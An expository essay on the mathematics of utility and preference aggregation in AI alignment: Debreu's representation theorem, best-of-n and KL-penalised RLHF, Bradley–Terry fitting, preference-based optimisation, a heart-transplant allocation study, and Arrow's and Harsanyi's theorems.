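Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) state in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* that a complete, transitive and continuous preference on a topological space has a continuous utility function. They do not require the space to be separable or second countable. The claim is false without such a condition, as the safety officer's ranking in its order topology shows. It is true if finitely many numbers, such as incomes and tax rates, describe each state of society.

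They cite the theorem to justify giving each member of a society a utility function over its possible states. They acknowledge that it does not settle whether differences in utility are meaningful or whether utilities are comparable between people. Both questions matter because their method combines everyone's utilities and averages the result over uncertain futures. They also assume that all utilities lie between two fixed bounds. This assumption is harmless for ordinal utilities, because a strictly increasing function can map any set of numbers into a bounded interval.

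*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) gives the same three conditions and also omits a countability condition. The omission doesn't matter here because the candidates are lists of d numbers. If the candidates come from texts, there are countably many, so even continuity is unnecessary.

Yao and colleagues use the theorem to justify the existence of a true reward function, which they then try to estimate from comparisons. They add three assumptions that do not follow from it:

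- The reward is a weighted sum of the features.
- Only a few of the weights differ from zero.
- The chance of choosing one candidate over another is a known function of the difference in reward, such as the logistic function.

The first assumption excludes some continuous preferences. Suppose a reviewer ranks responses by safety times helpfulness, s × h. Then (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie, so a weighted sum of s and h could match the ranking only if both weights were zero. But then (1, 1) would tie with them too, and the reviewer ranks it higher, so no weighted sum works. Yao and colleagues assume that the features already account for any such non-linearity, for instance by including s × h as a feature.

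### Choosing the best of n responses

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters. Given the pharmacist's responses A, B and C, the system returns A whether their utilities are 3, 2 and 0 or 9, 2 and 0.

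Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a formula for the average quality of the chosen response. Let u be the fraction of possible responses that score lower than a given response, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at that rank. If there are no ties, the average quality of the best of n is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the highest rank among n random responses. As n grows, it concentrates near u = 1. With n = 64, the chosen response has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of coming from the top 1%. The order near the top therefore matters much more than the order elsewhere.

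A larger n never lowers the average quality if Q never decreases, but it can if Q falls near the top. Gui and colleagues had a reward model called Tulu score 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems without giving it the questions. The share of correct choices peaked at n = 4 and was about 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. When they also gave it the questions, they found no statistically clear decline. In public data from several domains, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

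Rounding can also turn strict preferences into ties. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), each prompt has a pool of 960 responses whose rewards are stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. On average, only 6–40% of the rewards in a pool are distinct, depending on the set-up. Between 4 and 8, for example, bfloat16 can only store multiples of 1/32. Many ties therefore come from rounding rather than indifference, and best-of-n has to break them arbitrarily. The format also has at most 65,536 values, so it cannot represent a tie-free ranking of more texts than that, even though such a ranking has a utility function.

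The order of responses to each prompt is not enough if the system also compares rewards across prompts. In rejection sampling, developers train a model on its own highest-scoring responses, which can be either the best response to each prompt or the best responses overall. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four responses to each, the five highest-scoring responses include two to the third prompt and none to the fifth. If we add 0.3 to every reward for the fifth prompt, the best response to each prompt stays the same, but the overall top five now includes two responses to the fifth prompt and none to the first.

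*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave a separate constant for each prompt undetermined, so we cannot use them to decide whether to add this 0.3.

### Training with a penalty

In RLHF, developers usually penalise a policy π for moving away from a reference policy π₀, such as the model before this stage of training. For each prompt, they try to maximise

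(average reward) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where β is the weight of the penalty. KL(π, π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. Lambert derives the best policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, we get β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π = π*.

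For any two responses a and b, this gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π₀(a)/π₀(b)) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β).

The result therefore depends on differences in reward. Suppose a and b are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 1. Rewards of 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, while rewards of 3 and 0 give 0.95 and 0.05. Best-of-n makes the same choice with either pair of rewards.

We can undo the change by adjusting the penalty when there are two responses, since rewards of 3 and 0 with β = 3 also give 0.73 and 0.27. Adjusting the penalty may not be enough with three. The table shows the best policy for each of the pharmacist's two sets of utilities if A, B and C start out equally likely.

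| Rewards for A, B, C | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 9, 2, 0 | 1 | 99.90% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 9, 2, 0 | 3 | 87.2% | 8.5% | 4.3% |

Setting β = 3 makes the odds of A against C the same as in the first row, but B becomes much less likely. No choice of β can match all the odds, because the ratio of the differences is not the same in the two sets.

The size of a reward difference can determine which response is most common. If the reference policy produces response a 10% of the time and response b 90%, and β = 1, a reward difference of 1 in favour of a raises its probability to only 23%, but a difference of 3 raises it to 69%. When the penalty is weak, small differences have large effects. With β = 0.1 and two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, a difference of 0.5 gives the better one a probability of 99.3%. *AI Alignment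 From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that training can magnify apparently minor errors in the reward in this way.

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to preserve the correct ranking. This is true for best-of-n, and for training without a penalty if every policy is allowed, because always giving a top-ranked response is then optimal. But it is not true in general for penalised training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, note that two rewards with the same ranking can lead to different policies, even if we can choose β freely for each.

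They also identify an important exception, which applies when both rewards are weighted sums of the same features and the candidates are spread densely enough through the feature space. If the two rewards then give the same ranking, one set of weights must be a positive multiple of the other, and adjusting β makes the policies match. The differences are meaningful here only because the rewards are assumed to be weighted sums.

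A system can approximate π* without training the model. In soft best-of-n sampling, it generates n responses from the reference policy and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/β). Unlike ordinary best-of-n, this method uses the sizes of the rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the method's average reward falls short of π*'s by a fraction that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. With two equally likely responses, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1, the shortfall for n = 10 is at most about 4.4%.

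Penalised training depends on differences in reward, so developers can change its result by transforming the rewards. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* proposes replacing r with ln σ(r), where σ is the logistic function, so that improving an already good response counts for less. This transformation is strictly increasing, so it has no effect on best-of-n, but it does change penalised training. With β = 1 and two responses that are equally likely before training, one with reward 3 and the other with reward 0, it lowers the probability of the better response after training from 95% to 66%.

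But if we first subtract 3 from both rewards, which leaves the Bradley–Terry model unchanged, the transformation gives 91% instead. We cannot tell from the comparisons which result is right, so developers must decide what a reward of zero means for each prompt before they transform the rewards.

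## How is a stakeholder's utility estimated from comparisons?

Debreu's theorems guarantee that a continuous preference over lists of scores has a utility function, but they give no way to find its values from a few dozen choices. Every estimation method therefore assumes a form for the function, such as a weighted sum of the scores, and an error model, which specifies how a person's answers may depart from the utilities.

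### Fitting utilities to a table of choices

Suppose a nurse compares three versions of a patient leaflet, A, B and C. On different days she makes 15 choices between each pair. She chooses A over B, B over C and A over C 11 times each.

Let a, b and c stand for e^u(A), e^u(B) and e^u(C). In the Bradley–Terry model, she chooses A over B with probability a/(a + b), which is the logistic function of u(A) − u(B) in another form. If her choices are independent, the probability of all 45 is

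L = [a/(a + b)]¹¹ [b/(a + b)]⁴ × [b/(b + c)]¹¹ [c/(b + c)]⁴ × [a/(a + c)]¹¹ [c/(a + c)]⁴

= a²² b¹⁵ c⁸ / [(a + b)¹⁵ (b + c)¹⁵ (a + c)¹⁵].

Statisticians call L the likelihood, and the maximum-likelihood estimates are the utilities that make it as large as possible. The exponents 22, 15 and 8 are the total wins of A, B and C.

Adding a constant to all three utilities leaves the choice frequencies unchanged, so L has no single highest point unless we fix one utility in advance. We can set u(C) = 0, which makes c = 1.

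At the maximum, the slope of ln L with respect to each utility is zero. For A and B this gives

22 = 15a/(a + b) + 15a/(a + 1) and 15 = 15b/(a + b) + 15b/(b + 1).

Each leaflet's expected number of wins must therefore equal its actual number. The solution is a = 4 and b = 2, so u(A) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, u(B) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and u(C) = 0. This is the only maximum because ln L is strictly concave in the two free utilities. The fitted ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C, and these utilities make the nurse's choices almost 100 times as probable as three equal utilities would.

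| Pair | Times the first won | Observed frequency | Fitted frequency | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11 of 15 | 73.3% | 66.7% | 10 |
| B and C | 11 of 15 | 73.3% | 66.7% | 10 |
| A and C | 11 of 15 | 73.3% | 80.0% | 12 |

The nurse chose equally consistently in all three pairs. The model cannot reproduce this, because it makes the difference between A and C equal to the sum of the other two differences. With 15 choices per pair, a discrepancy of one win could easily be due to chance. With 1,500 choices per pair in the same proportions, the estimates would be the same, but A would have beaten C 1,100 times where the model predicts 1,200, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

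The method also returns utilities when the choices form a cycle. If the nurse had chosen C over A 11 times, with the other two rows unchanged, each leaflet would have 15 wins and all three estimates would be 0. Anyone who saw only the estimates would conclude that she was indifferent. To tell a cycle from indifference, a developer has to compare the fitted frequencies with the observed ones.

### When one candidate always wins

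Suppose instead that A wins all 30 of its comparisons, while B beats C 10 times out of 15. Raising u(A) always makes A's wins more probable and doesn't change the probability of any other result, so the likelihood has no maximum. If u(B) = ln 2 and u(C) = 0, the probability that A wins all 30 is about 74% when u(A) = 5 and 99.8% when u(A) = 10. A therefore ranks first, but the data don't determine how far ahead it is. The estimated difference between u(B) and u(C) approaches ln 2 as u(A) grows.

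The same thing happens if any group of candidates never loses to the others, since we can raise the whole group's utilities together. Otherwise, finite estimates exist, because the likelihood shrinks to zero if the utilities spread out without limit. As they spread, an ever wider gap opens between an upper and a lower group. Some member of the lower group has beaten a member of the upper one, and the probability of that win shrinks to zero, so the likelihood does too.

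One remedy is to limit the size of the estimates. Yao and colleagues do this by bounding the length of the vector of reward weights. The estimate then stops at the limit, so its size depends on the developer's choice of limit. Another is to add imaginary choices to the data. If A has beaten B 15 times out of 15, adding one win for each gives a difference in estimated utility of ln 16 ≈ 2.8, while adding half a win for each gives ln 31 ≈ 3.4. Best-of-n sampling would return A with either estimate, but training with a penalty would produce different policies.

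### GLISp-r

Estimating a separate utility for each leaflet gives no estimate for a fourth leaflet that nobody has compared. *GLISp-R* (Previtali, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2022) deals with options that vary continuously, such as the settings of a machine's controller. An engineer watches the machine run with two settings and says which result is better, or that they are equally good. The aim is to find the best setting in few comparisons.

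They use Debreu's theorem to turn this into an ordinary optimisation problem. Each option x is a list of n numbers, so a complete, transitive and continuous preference has a continuous utility function u. The best option is the one that minimises f(x) = −u(x). Since nobody can measure f, the algorithm GLISp-r builds a surrogate from the N options compared so far:

f̂(x) = β₁φ(‖x − x₁‖) + ... + β_Nφ(‖x − x_N‖).

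Here ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance from x to an earlier option xᵢ. In the experiments, φ(r) = 1/(1 + (sr)²), where s controls how quickly an option's influence fades with distance. The algorithm looks for small weights β that make f̂ at least 0.01 lower for the preferred option in each comparison and keep the values of f̂ for tied options within 0.01 of each other. It can violate a comparison, but this incurs a penalty, which is ten times higher for comparisons that involve the best option so far. The method allows for error through these penalties and doesn't use probabilities. The margin of 0.01 is arbitrary, so differences in f̂ do not measure strength of preference.

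For example, suppose a dial runs from 0 to 2 and the engineer prefers 1 to 0. With s = 1, the smallest suitable weights are 0.01 for setting 0 and −0.01 for setting 1. The surrogate is lowest at about 1.2, a setting the engineer has never seen.

To choose the next option, GLISp-r minimises

δ × (rescaled f̂) + (1 − δ) × (rescaled exploration term).

The exploration term is low far from the earlier options, where the sum of 1/‖x − xᵢ‖² is small. The next dial setting is again about 1.2 with δ = 0.95, and 2 with δ = 0. The engineer compares the new setting with the best one so far. If the engineer prefers the new one, δ stays the same; otherwise δ moves to the next value in the cycle 0.95, 0.7, 0.35, 0.

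Previtali and colleagues state a convergence theorem for this procedure. If the options form a closed and bounded set, the preference is complete, transitive and continuous, and the cycle includes δ = 0, then the best option found approaches the best one overall as the number of comparisons goes to infinity, whatever the procedure's other settings. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The argument is that exploration eventually comes arbitrarily close to every option, and continuity makes options near the best one almost as good. Continuity is needed because if someone wants exactly 0.7 and finds all other values equally bad, a search can get closer and closer to 0.7 without ever finding anything better.

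The theorem fails, however, when there are four or more variables. There, the average of the sum of 1/‖x − xᵢ‖² over a small sphere is never more than its value at the centre. The sum therefore has no minimum inside a box, and every step with δ = 0 chooses a point on the boundary. If the cycle contains only δ = 0, which the theorem allows, the algorithm can miss a best option in the interior however long it runs. The proof needs a single positive constant that works at every step, but it shows only that each step has its own. One could restore the guarantee by regularly comparing the option farthest from its nearest earlier option, since these options come arbitrarily close to every other.

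The experiments used known functions in place of people, so the answers were always consistent. A version that used only δ = 0 solved none of the problems with five variables. The full cycle did much better. It also solved two problems on which its predecessor, GLISp, often got stuck, succeeding in only 70 and 31 of 100 attempts.

### Gaussian processes

GLISp-r produces a single surrogate and doesn't indicate how reliable it is. Gaussian-process methods instead produce a probability distribution over utility functions. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) also starts from Debreu's theorem and infers the utility function from a person's choices.

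A Gaussian process gives the utilities of any finite set of candidates a joint normal distribution before the person answers any questions. A function called the kernel sets the correlations, usually so that similar candidates have similar utilities. Each answer then makes some utility functions more probable and others less so.

Suppose that before the pharmacist compares responses A and B, their utilities are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She prefers A to B and makes no errors. The utilities of two other responses have the same mean and standard deviation. One response is a rewording of A, and its utility has a correlation of 0.8 with A's and 0 with B's. The other is about a new topic, and its utility is independent of both A's and B's. Her one answer changes the distribution as follows.

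| Response | Mean utility | Standard deviation | Probability of being better than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.83 | 100% |
| B | −0.56 | 0.83 | – |
| Rewording of A | 0.45 | 0.89 | 86% |
| New topic | 0 | 1 | 67% |

The answer gives much information about the rewording but none about the utility of the response on the new topic. That response is probably better than B only because B has lost a comparison. A system could use the standard deviations to decide what to ask next, or to refer a doubtful case to a person. The estimates also stay finite when one candidate always wins, because the initial distribution makes very large utilities improbable.

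Benavoli and Azzimonti combine the same initial distribution with several models of error. In one, the person is always consistent, and in another, she cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are too close. Others add normally distributed noise. Allowing for errors would bring the probabilities in the table closer to 50%. The updated distribution is no longer normal, so the methods must approximate it or sample from it.

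The standard deviations are reliable only if the kernel and the model of error are accurate. If the kernel treats "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" as nearly identical, approval of the first will lead to a small standard deviation for the second.

### Heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used comparisons to estimate what people want from the system that allocates donor hearts in the United States. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, they argue that asking which of two patients should come first, as earlier studies of organ allocation often did, confuses means with ends. They instead asked people to compare the results of whole allocation policies, and used an algorithm to find a policy that achieves the preferred results.

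Each result is an outcome vector of six numbers:

- the average number of life years gained per donor heart
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are hard to match for biological reasons
- the average distance a heart travels, in miles.

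They rescaled each number to run from 0 to 1, with fewer miles counting as better.

They first assumed only that utility is monotone, meaning that it never falls when one of the rescaled numbers rises. They proved that this assumption is too weak in general, because finding the vector that maximises the sum of two people's monotone utilities can take a number of answers that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. The proof uses vectors in which half of the outcomes are equally high and the rest are zero. None of these vectors is at least as good as another on every outcome, so a person could approve of any selection of them, and we can't infer her view of one from her view of the others. There are 184,756 such vectors for 20 outcomes but only 20 for six outcomes, so the result does not by itself rule out a more flexible utility in this study.

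Zilberstein and colleagues therefore assumed a linear utility, u(x) = w₁x₁ + ... + w₆x₆, with no negative weights. Each question showed two hypothetical vectors, and the participant could choose either one or answer "too close to call". In one example, option B offered more life years than option A (10.4 against 9.7), higher survival on the waiting list (67.4% against 53.5%), a better rate for hard-to-match patients and shorter journeys. Option A gave more patients a transplant within a year and did better for disadvantaged communities.

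Every answer rules out some weights. With two outcomes and weights w and 1 − w, a preference for (0.8, 0.6) over (0.6, 0.8) implies that w is at least 1/2. In the first phase, the participant answers up to 30 questions. For each question, the algorithm takes a central point of the weights that remain possible and picks two outcome vectors that would tie under it, so that either answer rules out a substantial part of those weights. If the remaining range is still too wide, a second phase works through a list of millions of possible weight vectors. The participant ranks small random samples, and the algorithm discards every weight vector that the rankings rule out.

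If a participant has a linear utility and makes no errors, the estimated and true weight vectors, each scaled to length 1, are at most ε apart. The study used ε = 0.05, an angle of about 3 degrees. The estimated utility can then put two outcome vectors of length 1 in the wrong order only if their true utilities differ by less than about 0.07. Errors weaken this guarantee considerably. In simulations where answers could be wrong by up to 0.1 in utility, the distance stayed below 0.35, which is seven times the target.

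Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the survey, 14 of them with doctorates and 15 from the northeastern US. They each answered between 17 and 74 questions, averaging 39.8. The study excluded another 22 people who gave up after about eight questions on average. Zilberstein and colleagues do not report how many participants were transplant patients or clinicians.

Each participant then answered ten more questions, chosen at random. The fitted utilities agreed with 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding "too close to call" answers. The second figure rises to 93.6% if we allow disagreements of up to 0.1 in utility. The participants therefore did not exactly meet the conditions of the guarantee, either because they made errors or because their utilities were not linear.

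To look for non-linear preferences, the researchers gave language models the answers of the 13 participants who had also explained some of their choices in words. The linear utilities correctly predicted 82.3% of these participants' 130 extra answers. The best language model predicted 79.2%, or four fewer answers, even though it was given the linear predictions. This is some support for the linear form, although the researchers did not fit a non-linear utility function to the same answers.

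To combine the participants' preferences, Zilberstein and colleagues scaled each weight vector to length 1 and averaged the resulting preference directions. If each estimated direction is within ε of the participant's true direction, the average is within ε of the true average. Maximising the resulting utility is the same as maximising the average of the participants' scaled utilities.

The average depends on how each participant's weights are scaled. Suppose one participant cares only about life years and another cares equally about life years and survival. Scaled to length 1, their weights are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and the average, (0.85, 0.35), gives life years 2.4 times the weight of survival. If we instead scale each participant's weights to add up to 1, the average of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) is (0.75, 0.25), which gives life years 3 times the weight of survival. Both scalings describe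 each participant's own preferences equally well, so no comparison either participant makes can determine which scaling to use.

The researchers then trained a neural network on records from January to March 2019 to allocate hearts so as to maximise the combined utility. They tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. The table shows the average weights, scaled to add up to 1, and the outcomes of the current US policy and the new one.

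| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation | Current policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
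| Miles per heart | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

The new policy does better than the current one on everything except distance, so its advantage doesn't depend on precise weights. Someone who considered only life years and distance would have to put about 73% of the weight on distance to prefer the current policy. The weights matter more when the new policy is compared with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most life years to gain. That rule has a utility of 0.430, against 0.441 for the new policy. No participant compared the outcomes of these policies directly.

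Zilberstein and colleagues report that the current policy achieves 66% of the best possible utility and the new one 95%. The best possible utility, 0.466, comes from an allocation made with advance knowledge of which hearts and patients will arrive. But these percentages depend on where the zero of utility is set, and comparisons cannot determine that. The scale for life years starts at 5. If it started at 0, with the same unit, every utility would rise by about 0.11 and the 66% would become about 73%. Ratios of utility differences do not depend on the zero. The new policy closes 84% of the gap between the current policy and the best possible one, and the simple rule closes 77%.

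### Candidates unlike those compared

A fitted utility gives a number to every candidate its formula covers, even if nobody has compared anything similar, but Yao and colleagues measure the error of an estimated reward only on the pairs that people compared. With d features and n comparisons, the average squared error of maximum likelihood estimation is roughly proportional to d/n. If only k of the features matter, the best achievable error is roughly proportional to k ln(d/k)/n. For 1,000 features of which 10 matter, d is 1,000 and k ln(d/k) is about 46.

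However small this error is, it doesn't measure how accurate the estimate is for features that never differed within a pair. If the two responses in every comparison were in the same language, the weight on language cancels out of the likelihood. The data then fit equally well whether the stakeholder strongly prefers French or strongly dislikes it, and more comparisons of the same kind would not help. A system that chooses between a French and an English response would rely on whatever weight the fitting procedure happened to give language.

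The heart study also extrapolates, because the current policy gains 4.53 life years per heart, which is below the bottom of the scale that participants saw. The linear formula also assumes that participants would make the same trade-offs if all six outcomes improved together, and would not, for instance, care less about extra life years once survival on the waiting list was high. Their answers cannot test this assumption, because the vectors they compared all had length 1 after rescaling, so none was better than another on every outcome.

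## How are the utilities of several stakeholders combined?

The heart transplant researchers had to scale each participant's weights before averaging them, and the participants' comparisons did not determine which scaling to use. The same difficulty arises whenever a system adds up utilities. Suppose one stakeholder ranks three candidates A ≻ B ≻ C and another ranks them C ≻ B ≻ A. If the utilities of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0 for the first stakeholder and 0, 2 and 3 for the second, the sums are 3, 4 and 3, so B comes first. But the utilities 9, 2 and 0 represent the first stakeholder's ranking equally well. They change the sums to 9, 4 and 3, so A comes first, although neither ranking has changed.

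Under Debreu's 1954 theorems, we can apply a different strictly increasing transformation to each person's utilities without changing the preferences they represent, so the utilities are ordinal and cannot be compared between people.

Cardinal utility alone does not remove the problem. If the first stakeholder's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are 3, 2 and 0, then 9, 6 and 0 describe the same choices between lotteries. The sums are then 9, 8 and 3, so A comes first again.

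### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that rankings alone are too little information for any reasonable rule. Suppose there are at least three options and finitely many stakeholders, and that a rule turns their utilities into a weak order, the social ranking. In the form that Berdoz and Wattenhofer give, the theorem concerns four conditions:

- Universality: the rule produces a social ranking for every combination of utility functions.
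- Weak Pareto: if every stakeholder strictly prefers x to y, then x ranks above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of x and y depends only on the stakeholders' utilities for x and y.
- Ordinal invariance: applying a strictly increasing function to one stakeholder's utilities does not change the social ranking.

With three or more options, any rule that meets all four conditions has a dictator, a stakeholder whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows. Majority voting meets the conditions without a dictator when there are only two options, but with more options majorities can form a Condorcet cycle, so it does not always produce a weak order.

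The proof is short for two stakeholders if we also require two options to tie whenever each stakeholder gets the same utility from both. Universality and independence then imply that the social ranking of options depends only on the pair of utilities each option gives the stakeholders. If one option gives them utilities (4, 4) and another gives them (1, 9), ordinal invariance lets us replace the 1 with any other number below 4 and the 9 with any other number above 4 without changing how the two options rank. So all such options rank above (4, 4), or all tie with it, or all rank below it. They cannot all tie, because (1, 9) and (2, 10) would then tie with each other, although both stakeholders prefer (2, 10).

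Suppose these options all rank above (4, 4), so the second stakeholder gets her way. If we relabel (1, 9) as (4, 4) and (4, 4) as (7, 1), then (4, 4) ranks above (7, 1), so she also gets her way when the first stakeholder wants to move away from (4, 4). Since we can relabel (4, 4) as any other pair, she prevails in every conflict. She also prevails when the first stakeholder is indifferent. For example, (4, 9) ranks above (3, 8) by weak Pareto, and (3, 8) ranks above (4, 4), so (4, 9) ranks above (4, 4). If the options all rank below (4, 4) instead, the first stakeholder is the dictator by the same reasoning.

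### Comparing utilities between people

A rule can avoid a dictator and keep the other conditions only if it uses more information than Debreu's theorem provides. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list several levels of such information. They also require anonymity, meaning that exchanging two stakeholders' utility functions does not change the result. When more comparisons between people are meaningful, the result has to stay the same under fewer changes to the utilities.

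| What is meaningful | Changes that must not affect the result | Rules that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | A separate increasing function for each person | None |
| Each person's utility differences | A separate unit and zero for each person | None |
| Who is better off | The same increasing function for everyone | Minimum, maximum, median |
| Who gains more | A common change of unit, a separate zero for each person | Sum |
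| Who is better off and who gains more | A common change of unit and zero | All of the above, generalised Gini |
| Ratios between people's utilities | A common change of unit | All of the above, other power means |

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's table omits the median and the generalised Gini function, which both meet the conditions they list, though they also mention further technical assumptions. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the Gini function as one way to combine separate rewards for each stakeholder. It sorts the stakeholders' utilities from lowest to highest and adds them with decreasing weights, so the worst-off stakeholder counts most.

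Berdoz and Wattenhofer use power means. For N stakeholders with positive utilities, the power mean is

W_q = [(u₁^q + ... + u_N^q)/N]^(1/q).

The parameter q determines how much low utilities count. If q = 1, W_q is the ordinary mean. As q approaches 0, W_q approaches the geometric mean, which is the Nth root of the product of the utilities. W_q approaches the lowest utility as q goes to −∞ and the highest utility as q goes to +∞.

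Suppose one plan gives two stakeholders utilities of 1 and 9, and another gives them 4 each. The first plan has the higher mean (5 against 4), but the second has the higher geometric mean (4 against 3) and the higher minimum (4 against 1). The two plans tie under the power mean with exponent q = 1/2. A higher q favours the first plan and a lower q favours the second, and the developer has to choose q because neither stakeholder's preferences determine it.

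The next table shows what happens if we change how we record the utilities. Each cell gives the scores of the first and second plans.

| Change | New utilities | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 9), (4, 4) | 5, 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 4 |
| First person's × 10 | (10, 9), (40, 4) | 9.5, 22 | 9.5, 12.6 | 9, 4 |
| First person's + 10 | (11, 9), (14, 4) | 10, 9 | 9.9, 7.5 | 9, 4 |
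| Everyone's + 10 | (11, 19), (14, 14) | 15, 14 | 14.5, 14 | 11, 14 |
| Everyone's square root | (1, 3), (2, 2) | 2, 2 | 1.7, 2 | 1, 2 |

The mean requires a common unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by 10 can change which plan scores highest. The minimum requires utility levels to be comparable between people, because rescaling or shifting one person's utilities enough changes the minimum. The geometric mean needs no common unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by 10 multiplies every plan's score by the same amount. Vamplew and colleagues report this as an argument for using it in reinforcement learning, where it is called Nash social welfare. But the geometric mean requires a meaningful zero for each person, such as the value of having no plan, and neither Debreu's theorem nor the expected utility theorem supplies one.

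### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi argued for adding utilities from a different starting point. He assumed that society, like its members, has preferences over lotteries. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, gives a general version of his theorem. Suppose that each stakeholder i ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function uᵢ, and society ranks them by the expected value of a utility function v. Then the following two statements are equivalent:

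- Whenever every stakeholder is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too.
- There are numbers a₁, ..., aₙ and b such that v(x) = a₁u₁(x) + ... + aₙuₙ(x) + b for every outcome x.

We can choose positive weights a₁, ..., aₙ if and only if society also strictly prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one stakeholder does and all the others find it at least as good.

When there are finitely many outcomes, the proof uses linear algebra. Suppose a list of changes in probability, one for each outcome, adds up to zero and leaves every stakeholder's expected utility the same. Adding a small enough multiple of these changes to a lottery that gives every outcome an equal chance produces a second lottery. Every stakeholder is indifferent between the two lotteries, so society is too, which means the changes also leave the expected value of v the same. Since this holds for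 every such list, v must be a weighted sum of u₁, ..., uₙ and a constant. The other direction follows by taking expected values on both sides of the formula.

The condition excludes some ways of favouring the worst off. For example, a fourth candidate, D, might give both stakeholders a utility of 1.5. A coin toss between A and C gives each of them the same expected utility, so both are indifferent between the toss and D, and the condition requires society to be indifferent too. But either result of the toss leaves one stakeholder with nothing. A society that ranks lotteries by the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off would therefore strictly prefer D, which violates the condition. According to Hosoya, this exclusion of the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which gives priority to the worst off, was central to Amartya Sen's objection in the 1970s.

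The weights also depend on how we scale the stakeholders' utilities. If we triple u₁, we must divide its weight by three to keep society's ranking the same. A larger weight therefore does not show that society cares more about someone unless we already have a common unit. The weights are not always unique either. If two stakeholders have the same utility function u and society's utility is v = 2u, their weights could be 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 3 and −1.

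Scholars also disagree about whether the sum measures welfare at all. Hosoya reports that Harsanyi discussed von Neumann–Morgenstern utility as if it measured how much an outcome improves someone's life. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned against this reading, because the utility comes from choices between risky options. Harsanyi's defenders replied that the theorem is pure mathematics and does not depend on how utility is interpreted.

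The interpretation matters when the two kinds of utility differ. Suppose one plan gives two people improvements of 9 and 0, another gives them 4 each, and each person's utility for lotteries is the square root of the improvement. The first plan has the larger total improvement (9 against 8), but the second has the larger total lottery utility (4 against 3). Following Harsanyi with equal weights, society chooses the second plan. In 1999 Charles Harvey proved a similar theorem for utilities that measure the size of improvements. Under that theorem, again with equal weights, society chooses the first plan.

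Hosoya proves that if the conditions of both theorems hold, the two kinds of utility are the same for every person, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The proof assumes, among other things, that utilities are continuous and that any combination of individual utility levels can occur. The result holds because the sums of both kinds of utility represent the same social ranking of riskless outcomes, and two additive utilities for the same ranking can differ only in their zeros and a common multiplier, which rules out one being the square root of the other.

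Hosoya concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks, which vindicates part of the earlier criticism. Anyone who wants an AI system to maximise a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities as a measure of welfare must assume that people's attitudes to risk reveal the size of their gains.

### Alignment as expected social welfare

Berdoz and Wattenhofer use power means to define what it would mean for an AI system that runs a government to be aligned. Besides giving each citizen a bounded utility function, they assume that utilities are positive, that the population and its preferences never change, and that utilities are comparable enough for the chosen value of q. An agent is aligned if and only if it always takes actions that maximise

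E[W_q(s₁) + γW_q(s₂) + γ²W_q(s₃) + ...],

where W_q(sₜ) is the power mean of everyone's utilities in the state at time t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later welfare less weight.

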